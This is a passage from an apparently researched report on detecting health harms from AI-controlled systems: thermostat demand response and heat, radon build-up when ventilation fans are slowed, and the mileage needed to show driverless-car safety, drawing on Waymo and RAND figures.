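Overriding the remote adjustment is residents' main safeguard in these programmes. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* found that roughly 15% of participants in a Californian programme used an override to leave an event. A utility pilot, *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), had opt-out rates of 13% in summer and 6% in winter. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* reports a figure of 35% in data from ecobee's customers. Differences in programmes and definitions probably explain this range as much as differences between residents do.

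People who feel uncomfortable can override a thermostat quickly. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, occupants made 2 °F overrides after about 30 minutes on average and 8 °F overrides after about 15.

A low override rate is still weak evidence of safety. Old age can dull the sense of heat, and someone with dementia may not know how the thermostat works. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) also points out that utilities routinely remove participants who opt out often, which pushes the rate down. One of the two thermostat brands tested in the study lets the operator block overrides, though the researchers did not use that feature.

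Participants also have a financial reason not to override. They can forfeit their incentive if they do, according to *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025). A few hundred customers in Sacramento pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events, so running a 3-kilowatt air conditioner throughout a four-hour event would cost them $6 more.

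### Indoor temperature, illness and death

No published study appears to link remote thermostat adjustment to deaths or hospital admissions. Trials have measured energy use, temperature, overrides and satisfaction. The health evidence concerns hot and cold homes in general, and most of it uses outdoor temperatures because few people have a record of their bedroom temperature.

One exception is a 2013 study in New York by Uejio and colleagues, in which paramedics carried sensors into the buildings where they treated patients. The odds that a call was for breathing trouble were 1.63 times as high when a combined measure of indoor heat and humidity exceeded 26 °C, but the confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 2.68. The researchers found no such difference for heart patients. A home set to 76 °F (24.4 °C) and raised by 4 °F would reach 26.7 °C, just above that threshold, so a small effect is plausible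 but unproven.

Official records of heat deaths describe far worse conditions. After the 2021 heat dome, the coroners' service in British Columbia counted 619 heat-related deaths, 98% of them indoors. About two-thirds of the dead were 70 or older, and more than half lived alone. Most had no air conditioning, so their homes could not have joined a programme that adjusts air conditioners.

Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, records the state of the air conditioning when someone dies indoors from heat. The county counted 645 heat-related deaths in 2023, roughly a quarter of them indoors. Most of the people who died indoors had an air conditioner, but typically it was broken, switched off or without power. These records might not reveal a remote adjustment, because an investigator who finds an air conditioner running normally at 27 °C has little reason to ask who chose the setting.

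Working air conditioning protects people in extreme heat. Semenza and colleagues compared victims of Chicago's 1995 heat wave with neighbours who survived, and found that the odds of death were about 70% lower for people with a working air conditioner. But the study compared having cooling with having none, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of raising a thermostat by two degrees for four hours.

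Blood pressure can serve as a proxy for harm from cold. In a Japanese survey, Umishio and colleagues found that morning systolic pressure was 8.2 mmHg higher for each 10 °C drop in indoor temperature. At that rate, the 1.6 °C difference in the Indiana house would add about 1.3 mmHg. That increase is trivial for most individuals, but it could matter across a million homes if it lasted all winter.

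Adjusting thermostats remotely may also save lives by preventing blackouts. Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm and power failures of February 2021, most of them from hypothermia. If letting homes get slightly warmer in extreme heat or slightly colder in extreme cold keeps the power on, the programme could easily do more good than harm.

### Counting deaths that certificates miss

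Heat kills many people by straining a heart or lungs that were already weak. An autopsy usually cannot distinguish such a death from an ordinary heart attack, and a body found a day later no longer shows the person's temperature at death. Unless the doctor knows how hot the room was and considers it relevant, the death certificate will not mention heat. New York City attributes only a handful of deaths a year directly to heat stress, but its health department estimates that heat contributes to several hundred.

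Statisticians make such estimates by counting all deaths, regardless of the cause recorded on the death certificate, and subtracting the number expected. They base the expected number on the same season in other years, adjusting for population, long-term trends and sometimes influenza. Suppose a city would normally have 100 deaths a day but has 620 during a five-day heat wave. The excess is 620 − 500 = 120. If the expected number is uncertain by 3%, or 15 deaths, the standard deviation of the excess is √(620 + 15²), or about 29, by the method used earlier for an uncertain base rate. The 95% interval is then about 63 to 177.

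Chicago had an estimated 739 more deaths than expected in the week of 14–20 July 1995, while the medical examiner certified 514 heat-related deaths in the city for the whole month. Some excess deaths are of people who would have died within days anyway, so analysts also check whether deaths fall below the expected number afterwards.

Excess deaths can measure the effect of extreme weather, but they cannot isolate the effect of a thermostat programme. Suppose a tenth of the homes in the invented city take part, and remote control raises heat deaths in those homes by 10%. That would add about one death to a total that could be off by more than fifty in either direction.

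### Events fall on the most dangerous days

Utilities call events when demand peaks, which is when the weather is most dangerous. In Sacramento, the average maximum temperature on event days was 99–103 °F (37–39 °C), depending on the year. Comparing event days with other days would therefore make deaths caused by the heat look like effects of the thermostat adjustments.

Liddell and colleagues estimated how much electricity a programme saved on event days, when thermostats were adjusted remotely. Even the hottest days without an event are usually cooler than event days, so using them as a baseline makes the savings look too small. They matched each participant with a similar home outside the programme and compared how much each group's use changed. The same method works for illness. Suppose participants have 20 hospital admissions per 100,000 homes on comparison days and 29 on event days,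 while matched homes have 22 and 30. The weather explains about 8 of the 9 extra admissions among participants, which leaves 1. With 100,000 homes in each group, the standard deviation of that result is about 10, so a real study would need far more homes.

Households also behave differently depending on the weather. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), a study of thermostat data, finds that households tend to override their usual settings in extreme cold whether or not there is an emergency. Randomly assigning homes to events would address both problems. Homes with staggered start times are already treated differently on the same afternoon, so a utility could choose the groups by lottery at little cost.

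### When the harm falls on one home in a hundred

Randomisation does not help much if the harm affects few people and the study averages over everyone. Suppose frail residents live in 1% of homes and suffer 10% of some harm. If the base rate is 1 per 1,000 home-years across all homes, it is 1 per 100 in the frail homes. If a controller doubles the risk in those homes and changes nothing elsewhere, 100 expected cases across all homes become 110. The overall rate ratio is 1.1, which could be mistaken for a mild effect on everybody.

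The power formula given earlier yields very different requirements depending on which homes the researchers analyse:

| Homes analysed | Base rate per 1,000 home-years | Rate ratio | Home-years needed per arm | Fleet per arm that supplies them in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All homes | 1 | 1.1 | 1.65 million | 1.65 million homes |
| The 10% with an older resident, including all the frail homes | 1.8 | 1.55 | 36,000 | 360,000 homes |
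| The 1% with a frail resident | 10 | 2 | 2,400 | 240,000 homes |

In a study of only the frail homes, about 24 cases without the controller and 47 with it are enough to detect the doubling. The other 99% of homes contribute nine-tenths of the normal cases and none of the extra ones, so including them adds only noise. A fleet-wide study with 1.65 million home-years per arm would include 16,500 home-years per arm from frail homes, seven times as many as needed. It could still miss the doubling one time in five if nobody analysed those homes separately.

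Hours without an event dilute the effect in the same way. Fifteen four-hour events take up 60 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If events double everyone's risk while they last, and harms are otherwise spread evenly over the year, the annual rate rises by 0.7%. Detecting that would take about 336 million home-years per arm. Counting only harms during event hours reduces this to 3.4 million homes per arm for one summer. Heat can also kill a day or two later, so a real study would need to count harms over a longer window and include more homes.

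### The privacy cost of finding frail homes

The smaller study requires a list of where frail people live, which would also be useful to burglars, fraudsters and insurers. Thermostat companies may be able to compile one without asking residents, because motion sensors show who stays in all day and who is up at night. Californian utilities already have a partial list because they give cheaper electricity to customers who rely on medical equipment or need heating or cooling for certain medical conditions.

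The table suggests that the company doesn't need a precise list of frail residents. If it knows only which homes have an older resident, it needs a fleet about one and a half times as large as it would with that list, but less than a quarter as large as it would with no information. The company wouldn't have to hold even that information, because it could send a health agency the addresses in each arm, and the agency could match them with hospital records and return only two totals. The agency would then learn which homes have the thermostats, which is much less sensitive, but residents might reasonably want to be asked first.

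The company could protect frail residents without waiting for a study by exempting them from remote adjustments, but it would need to know which homes they live in.

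## Radon in airtight homes and cancers decades later

Lung cancer caused by radon, a radioactive gas, takes decades to appear, whereas extreme heat kills within hours or days. But researchers know roughly how much cancer a given concentration of radon causes, and a small plastic detector can measure it in three months. The evidence on radon in airtight homes concerns insulation, windows and ventilation equipment. No published study appears to have measured radon in homes where AI software controls the fans, so applying the evidence to such homes is an inference.

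### How radon gets in and builds up

Uranium in rock and soil decays through a chain of elements into radium and then radon, which can move through the ground because it is a gas. Radon disperses outdoors, but it also enters buildings through cracks in floors, construction joints and gaps around pipes. Warm air rising through a house lowers the pressure slightly near the floor, which draws in more air from the soil. Radon then decays into solid radioactive particles that lodge in the lungs, where their radiation can damage DNA.

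Researchers measure radon concentration in becquerels per cubic metre (Bq/m³), the number of radon atoms that decay each second in a cubic metre of air. The average in English homes is about 21. UK health authorities recommend reducing the concentration in any home above 200, ideally to below 100.

Running an extractor fan for an hour can clear cooking fumes, but intermittent ventilation works poorly against radon, which enters a home day and night. A controller that saves energy by running fans only when people are at home will therefore be poor at removing radon.

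Suppose a house has 20 Bq/m³ while its fans replace half of the air every hour. New software turns the fans off for the eight hours when the residents are out, leaving leaks that replace only a tenth of the air per hour. Radon climbs to 64 Bq/m³ by the time they return, then falls back over the evening. The average over the whole day is 32 Bq/m³, so a detector on a shelf records a 60% rise. The residents missed the worst hours, and the average while they are at home is 25.5 Bq/m³, a rise of just over a quarter. If the software instead turned the fans off while they slept and they left the house on waking, the detector would record the same 32 Bq/m³, but their own average would be about 33. (These figures ignore radon's own decay, which is slow by comparison.)

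### Airtight homes with and without working fans

Sealing a home can raise or lower radon, depending on how the home is ventilated. In *Radon concentration in conventional and new energy efficient multi-storey apartment houses*, Yarmoshenko, Onishchenko and colleagues (2020) measured radon in 478 flats in four Russian cities. New energy-efficient buildings averaged 49 Bq/m³, compared with 21 in standard blocks built between 1970 and 1990. Russian apartment blocks generally have natural ventilation, which relies on fresh air entering through leaks in the outer walls and windows.

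*An Investigation into Indoor Radon Concentrations in Certified Passive House Homes* (Mc Carron, Meng and Colclough, 2020) found low radon in 97 homes in Ireland and the UK that meet a very strict airtightness standard. These homes averaged 36 Bq/m³, compared with 77 for homes across Ireland and 88 for 25 ordinary homes near some of them. All 97 had balanced mechanical ventilation, in which one fan supplies outdoor air, another extracts stale air, and a heat exchanger passes warmth between the two streams. The ventilation may not be the only reason for the low radon, because Irish rules have required radon protection in new buildings in high-radon areas since 1998.

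According to Yarmoshenko and colleagues, radon in Finnish houses built in 1955–1964 averaged 104 Bq/m³. The average reached 150 by the end of the 1990s, after builders had made houses more energy-efficient, and fell to 95 in houses built in 2006–2008, after building codes began to require mechanical ventilation. Mechanical ventilation matters most where the ground gives off a lot of radon. In areas of very high risk, Niculita-Hirzel reports a typical level of 96 Bq/m³ in mechanically ventilated homes and 251 in naturally ventilated ones.

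People in very airtight homes therefore depend on fans that keep running, and a controller that slowed the fans to save electricity would remove some of that protection. Mc Carron and colleagues warn that mechanical ventilation can also lower the indoor pressure and draw in more radon, and passive house certification requires the supply and extract flows to match within 10%. If a learning controller slowed the supply fan more than the extract fan, radon could rise even though plenty of air was leaving the house. But a controller with a radon sensor could do better than a fixed schedule by running the fans longer in homes with high radon.

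### Radon in 470,689 UK homes

The largest set of measurements comes from Symonds, Rees and colleagues (2019), in *Home energy efficiency and radon*. They matched radon readings taken in 470,689 UK homes between 1980 and 2015 with a database of energy improvements. Residents usually placed one detector in the living room and one in a bedroom, and returned both after three months.

A few homes have extremely high readings, so the researchers compared geometric means, which are averages taken on a logarithmic scale. Homes whose only recorded improvement was double glazing had 67% more radon than homes with no recorded improvement (95% confidence interval 44% to 89%). The difference was 47% for loft insulation (26% to 69%) and 32% for wall insulation (11% to 53%).

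A homeowner cannot use these figures to predict how much radon will rise after new windows go in, because Symonds and colleagues compared different homes, often measured in different years. Only 16% of the readings came after a recorded improvement. The comparison group included every home measured before its first entry in the database, and some homes in the group may have had unrecorded improvements. About half of the readings came from south-west England, where radon levels are high, and the researchers had no data on the geology under each home.

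The measurement dates may distort the comparison even more. Within the comparison group, readings taken after 2000 were 33% higher than earlier ones, perhaps because later surveys targeted high-radon areas. The improved homes also had later readings on average. If every improved home had been measured after 2000 and every comparison home before, this trend would explain the whole 32% for wall insulation and reduce the 67% for double glazing to about 26% (1.67 / 1.33). The dates overlapped, so the distortion is probably smaller.

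The results for loft insulation are also puzzling. Homes with less than 25 mm had a geometric mean radon level of 77 Bq/m³, while those with 300 mm or more had 55 Bq/m³. However, each group contains fewer than 500 homes, and thick loft insulation does not necessarily make a house less draughty.

By contrast, Symonds and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 40,000 homes that had the location data needed to account for geology. It found 66% more radon in homes with double glazing. Sealing a home without adding ventilation very probably raises radon, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

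### A projection of 278 deaths a year

Milner, Shrubsole and colleagues (2014), in *Home energy efficiency and radon related risk of lung cancer*, modelled the effect of sealing almost all homes in England. They simulated airflow through ten types of dwelling, matched the results to radon surveys, and cut average air leakage in the model by nearly half. The average radon concentration rose by 57%, from 21.2 to 33.2 Bq/m³. Assuming 16% more lung cancer for every 100 Bq/m³, they projected 278 extra deaths a year at the peak.

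A rough calculation gives a similar number. If each extra becquerel raises the risk of lung cancer by 0.16%, twelve raise it by 1.9%. England had about 28,000 lung cancer deaths a year, and the model halves that figure because smoking has declined. An increase of 1.9% on 14,000 deaths is about 270 more deaths a year.

Cancers from radon appear long after exposure. Milner and colleagues assumed almost no extra risk in the first ten years and nearly the full risk after twenty, with the yearly loss of life reaching its peak after about forty. *Risk Assessment for Radon Exposure in Various Indoor Environments* describes a US model that gives no weight to the latest five years of exposure, full weight to exposure from 5 to 14 years ago, 78% to exposure from 15 to 24 years ago, and 51% to anything earlier.

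On these assumptions, a controller that began raising radon in 2026 would cause few deaths before 2036. If engineers corrected it in 2046, the residents would still carry the risk from twenty years of exposure, and the last five of those years would not yet have begun to count. (Time limits on legal claims for such late injuries belong to the section on liability.)

Milner and colleagues also modelled installing heat-recovery ventilation in the most airtight fifth of homes, and simpler vents and extractor fans in all homes. The average radon level fell to 19.6 Bq/m³, slightly below the present level. When they assumed that 10% of the heat-recovery systems failed, affecting 2% of all homes, the average rose only to 21.8 Bq/m³, but some of the affected homes could exceed 1,000 Bq/m³. Such mechanical faults mostly occur in one home at a time, whereas a bad software update could slow the fans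 in every connected home in the same week.

An alarm set at the official limit of 200 Bq/m³ would miss most of the harm. In the model, sealing raises the share of homes above that limit from 0.6% to 2.0%, but most of the extra deaths occur in the millions of homes that stay well below it. If risk is proportional to concentration, a rise from 20 to 32 Bq/m³ adds as much risk as a rise from 200 to 212, and far more people live in homes near the lower level. A policy brief from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM, 2021) makes the same point. A company that controls fans in many homes would need to track the average radon level across all of them as well as the number above the limit.

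### Where the 16% comes from

In *Radon in homes and risk of lung cancer*, Darby, Hill and colleagues (2005) pooled 13 case-control studies from nine European countries. A case-control study compares the past exposure of people who have a disease with that of similar people who do not. The pooled data covered 7,148 people with lung cancer and 14,208 without it, and the exposure was the radon in the homes they had lived in over the previous 5 to 34 years.

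*Radiation and cancer risk* reports that cancer risk rose by 8% (confidence interval 3% to 16%) for every 100 Bq/m³ of measured radon. Correcting for random measurement errors doubled the estimate to 16% (5% to 31%). These errors make radon levels appear to vary more between homes than they do. The same difference in cancer risk is then spread over too wide a range of radon, so the estimated risk per becquerel is too low.

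Other estimates are similar. A pooling of seven North American studies found an 11% increase (0% to 28%). Ritchie, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, cite a 2020 analysis of 28 studies that also found an 11% increase. They cite a 2021 analysis that found a 15% increase among people who had never smoked, so smoking alone can't explain the link.

In Britain, a study that adjusts imperfectly for smoking is likely to underestimate the harm from radon, because poorer people are more likely to smoke and tend to live in homes with less radon. Symonds and colleagues found about 29% less radon in homes rented from local authorities than in owner-occupied ones, perhaps partly because more of the rented homes are flats.

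### The dispute over low concentrations

Most health agencies use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to concentration all the way down to zero. The projection of 278 deaths depends on this assumption. The European association remained statistically significant among people whose homes had averaged less than 200 Bq/m³, according to *Effects of spatial variation in dose delivery*. But no study of this size could show directly that 32 Bq/m³ is worse than 20, because the expected difference in risk is only 2%.

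Mc Carron and colleagues cite researchers who argue that such studies cannot reveal the true shape of the curve, and who see no significant risk at low concentrations. *Human Health Impacts of Residential Radon Exposure*, a review of 55 case-control studies, partly supports them. It found that radon exposure overall was associated with 1.36 times the odds of lung cancer, but it found no significant increase per 100 Bq/m³. However, the studies it combined differed greatly in region, period and radon level.

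Some individual studies have found no clear effect, but they were often too small to rule one out. A New Jersey study with 561 patients estimated a 5% increase in lung cancer risk per 100 Bq/m³, with a confidence interval from a 14% decrease to a 56% increase. That range includes both no effect and the European estimate of 16%.

The official US estimate of 21,100 radon deaths a year has a different weakness because it extrapolates from miners, whose exposure was often more than ten times what people typically receive at home in a lifetime. Cao, MacNaughton and colleagues (2017), in *Radon-induced lung cancer deaths may be overestimated*, point out that many miners also breathed diesel exhaust, which causes lung cancer too. They calculate that allowing for diesel would lower the US total by 9–26%, but they had no diesel measurements from the mines where these miners worked and used figures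 from other mines. Their criticism doesn't affect the European estimate, which comes from homes.

Some risk at ordinary concentrations seems likely, since the evidence includes direct studies of homes as well as extrapolation from miners, but the size of that risk is uncertain. Replacing 16% with the ends of its confidence interval changes the estimate of 278 deaths to between about 90 and 540, and it would be lower still if there were a threshold below which radon did no harm.

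### Counting deaths or measuring radon

Now suppose that average radon is 20 Bq/m³, that an AI controller raises it by 60% to 32, and that 50 people per 100,000 die of lung cancer each year. The extra 12 Bq/m³ raises the death rate by 12 × 0.16%, or 1.92%, which is about one more death per 100,000 people a year. The power formula used throughout gives

T = 7.85 × 2.0192 / (0.0005 × 0.0192²), or about 86 million person-years per arm.

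Splitting England's whole population in half would supply that in about three years, after about twenty years for the full effect to develop.

Even that enormous trial could give a wrong result if its halves differed slightly. Milner and colleagues assumed that 21% of people smoke and that smokers have 25 times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. Under those assumptions, if 21.5% smoked in one half and 21.0% in the other, the half with more smokers would have 2% more lung cancer deaths, the same increase that the radon causes.

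Measuring radon takes far less. Symonds and colleagues found a geometric standard deviation of 3.2, which means that about two-thirds of homes lie between the geometric mean divided by 3.2 and the geometric mean multiplied by 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is ln 3.2, or 1.16, and a 60% rise is ln 1.6, or 0.47. The formula for comparing averages gives

n = 2 × 7.85 × 1.16² / 0.47², or about 96 homes per arm.

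One three-month measurement in each home adds up to 24 home-years per arm. Detector imprecision hardly affects the number of homes needed, because radon levels vary much more between homes. Adding a further random error of 25% to every reading would raise that number only to 101 per arm.

| Rise in average radon | Extra lung cancer deaths | Person-years per arm, counting deaths | Homes per arm, measuring radon once |
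|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (20 to 32 Bq/m³) | 1.9% | 86 million | 96 |
| 30% (20 to 26 Bq/m³) | 1.0% | 340 million | 310 |
| 10% (20 to 22 Bq/m³) | 0.3% | 3.1 billion | 2,300 |

The logarithmic comparison describes the typical home, but total deaths depend on the ordinary average, which a few high-radon homes can dominate. Detecting a 60% rise in the ordinary average would take roughly 220 homes in each group. The company would also have to assign the controllers at random and measure both groups in the same season, because geology and weather affect radon more than most fan settings do.

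### Hazards that nobody is measuring

A radon detector can replace millions of person-years of observation only because earlier researchers counted deaths, and only if their estimate of the risk is right. (Proxies in medicine have sometimes misled doctors badly, as a later section describes.)

*Attributable risk of lung cancer deaths due to indoor radon exposure* reports that deaths from lung disease rose among some Central European miners in the sixteenth century, but that nobody suspected radon as the cause until the twentieth. *Radon and Lung Cancer* dates the hypothesis to 1913.

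The discovery that smoking causes lung cancer also depended on studying people who were already ill. In 1950, Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll, who also worked on the European radon analysis, compared about 700 lung cancer patients with as many other patients. Several hundred cases were enough because smoking has such a large effect. If a new fan schedule let an unsuspected vapour from a building material accumulate, radon detectors would not register it. Counts of illness might eventually reveal a danger as great as smoking, but they would probably miss a 2% excess from an unknown cause.

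Anyone investigating later would need to know how the fans had run. In *Risk of lung cancer associated with residential radon exposure in south-west England*, Darby, Whitley and colleagues (1998) measured radon at the addresses where 982 patients and 3,185 other people had lived over a 30-year period ending five years before the interview. A new reading is a reasonable guide to past levels because the ground under a house changes little, but fan software may change every few months. Investigators in 2056 will be able to work out how a home's fans ran in 2026 only if someone has kept the logs and the address they belong to.

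## Driverless cars and the mileage needed to show safety

Researchers can count the harm from driverless cars more fully than the harm from any other AI-controlled physical system. A crash injures people at once, whereas a cancer caused by radon takes decades to appear. Companies in the United States also have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Even so, nobody can yet say with statistical confidence whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

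### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US policy research organisation RAND, examined whether developers could prove by test-driving that driverless cars are safe. Its benchmark was American traffic in 2013, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

A fleet needs the fewest miles to show that it is safe if it never has a fatal crash. By the rule of three, it would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles.

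Real fleets will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. The 95% margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. They also calculated the mileage needed to show, with 80% power, that the cars are 20% safer than people. For this they treated the human rate as exactly known and used a one-sided test, both of which keep the required mileage as low as possible.

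| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

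If the cars were only 5% safer, showing it for deaths would take 215 billion miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones calls such figures silly because real fleets can be much larger. Kalra had made a similar point herself in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), calculating that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, replies in the same exchange as Jones that RAND was asking what anyone can know before allowing mass operation. Putting 10,000 cars on public roads is already a deployment, and it exposes the public to risk while the evidence accumulates.

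### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company's *Safety Impact* data page. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for random (Poisson) variation in the number of Waymo's own crashes.

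| Crash outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo's crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

Driverless cars have produced plenty of data on injuries and airbag deployments. They have had only three serious crashes, but that is enough to show a large reduction, because human drivers would have had 58 over the same mileage.

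Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that RAND calculated were needed. The three serious crashes may include deaths, so the 95% reduction in the bottom row is weak evidence about fatal crashes alone. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national one, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of showing any reduction.

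Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88, probably because the driver behind is often a human. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports from all operators of driverless cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck it, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

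In 2025, Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*.

The main independent estimate shows a smaller but still large reduction in crashes. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, per mile, than human drivers. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.32, and Poisson variation alone gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.40.

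### Disputes about the human benchmark

Human drivers do not report many of their crashes, whereas Waymo must report even alleged minor injuries. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, go unreported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 26% of the human rate instead of 18%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction and still show large reductions.

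Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. But Jang found that these descriptions often leave things out. Among crashes where the company's form named a police agency, 46% looked too minor to report because the description never mentioned the police. These omissions could make Waymo look safer than it is, but even if Teoh and colleagues had missed as many of Waymo's crashes as they counted, the rate ratio would be only 0.63.

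Both comparisons exclude freeways, but only Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area, which probably makes Waymo look worse because dense districts have more crashes. This may partly explain the gap in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police could also be responsible. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

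Waymo's cars are newer than most and have better safety features, but this explains little of why they have fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles.

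A robotaxi often has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often the more severe crashes injure someone. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that open an airbag have fallen about as much as crashes that injure someone.

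The hardest objection to settle is that much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. The company supplies the mileage for its own studies and for the IIHS study, and it writes the descriptions of its crashes. Outsiders can match its published list of crashes to the federal reports, but there is no federal record of its miles. Other companies publish too little mileage data for a similar comparison, so these results apply only to Waymo.

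None of these disputes is likely to reverse a reduction of about 80%, but they would obscure a small one. If the human rate were known exactly, 215 million miles would be enough to detect a 10% difference in injury crashes, and Waymo has driven further than that. But Kalra and Paddock cited an earlier estimate that 25% of injuries go unreported. Using that figure instead of 32% would lower Waymo's human benchmark by 9%, which is almost as large as the 10% difference.

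### Miles driven by older software

Waymo has combined miles from many versions of its software and vehicles. Les Chambers argues that past operation loses its value as evidence whenever someone changes a line of code or a parameter in a neural network. Waymo replies that vehicle safety researchers often combine versions, that recent miles make up a growing share of its total, and that splitting the data reduces statistical power.

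Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly four million a week. If an update doubled its injury-crash rate, the company would need about 15 million miles, or four weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 10% increase would take 1.2 billion miles, or about six years at that pace. A version with twice the injury-crash rate of the others would still have only about a third of the human rate, so Waymo could compare very well with human drivers even while its software was getting worse.

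Crash counts can also miss faulty behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Its recall filing reported no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in the injury figures. The company said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) says that most of the reported incidents came after that date, and that the agency began examining the fix in November 2026. Waymo drove many more miles after the fix than before it, so this does not prove that the fix made no difference.

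Besides the software, a remote assistant's mistake contributed to one incident in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped and sent the assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered no, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

Strigini uses earlier miles, even after the car has changed, as evidence that adds to engineers' existing confidence in its safety. If design reviews and simulations make engineers 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, they might give a 10% chance that it equals the human rate. The chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is 90% at the lower rate and 34% at the human rate, so a run of that length without a death raises their confidence in the lower rate to 96%. If they then think an update has a 5% chance of raising a safe car's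 death rate to the human level, their confidence falls to 91%.

The result depends heavily on how sure the engineers were at first. If they were only 50% sure, the same clean record would raise that to 73%. They also have to justify the 5%, and they cannot use the earlier miles to do so.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes related work by Bishop and colleagues on extending a deployment in stages. They consider it inevitable that safe operation so far will give developers the confidence to justify the next stage, and they propose a method to limit the risk if that confidence is mistaken.

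### What the crash reports contain

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* first required companies to report automated-vehicle crashes in 2021. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company named in the order must report a crash if its automated driving system was running at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and the outcome met certain criteria. These include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag opening, a towed vehicle, a collision with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, and certain property damage. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly.

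Driverless cars record much of the detail of their crashes. Land Line reports that a Waymo hit a schoolchild in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators used footage from the car's cameras and a school's to establish that the car had been travelling at 17 miles per hour and struck her near its front-right headlight.

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Companies can also ask the agency to keep the software version and the description of the crash confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare versions. Teoh and colleagues read every description, but they call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* says the 2025 changes to the reporting program did little about companies that report too few crashes.

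The order was also due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, although the agency planned to make it permanent. Waymo was still filing reports under it in October 2026.

### What a home heating or ventilation system lacks

| Condition | Driverless car | Home heating or ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the harm | Usually seconds | Hours to decades |
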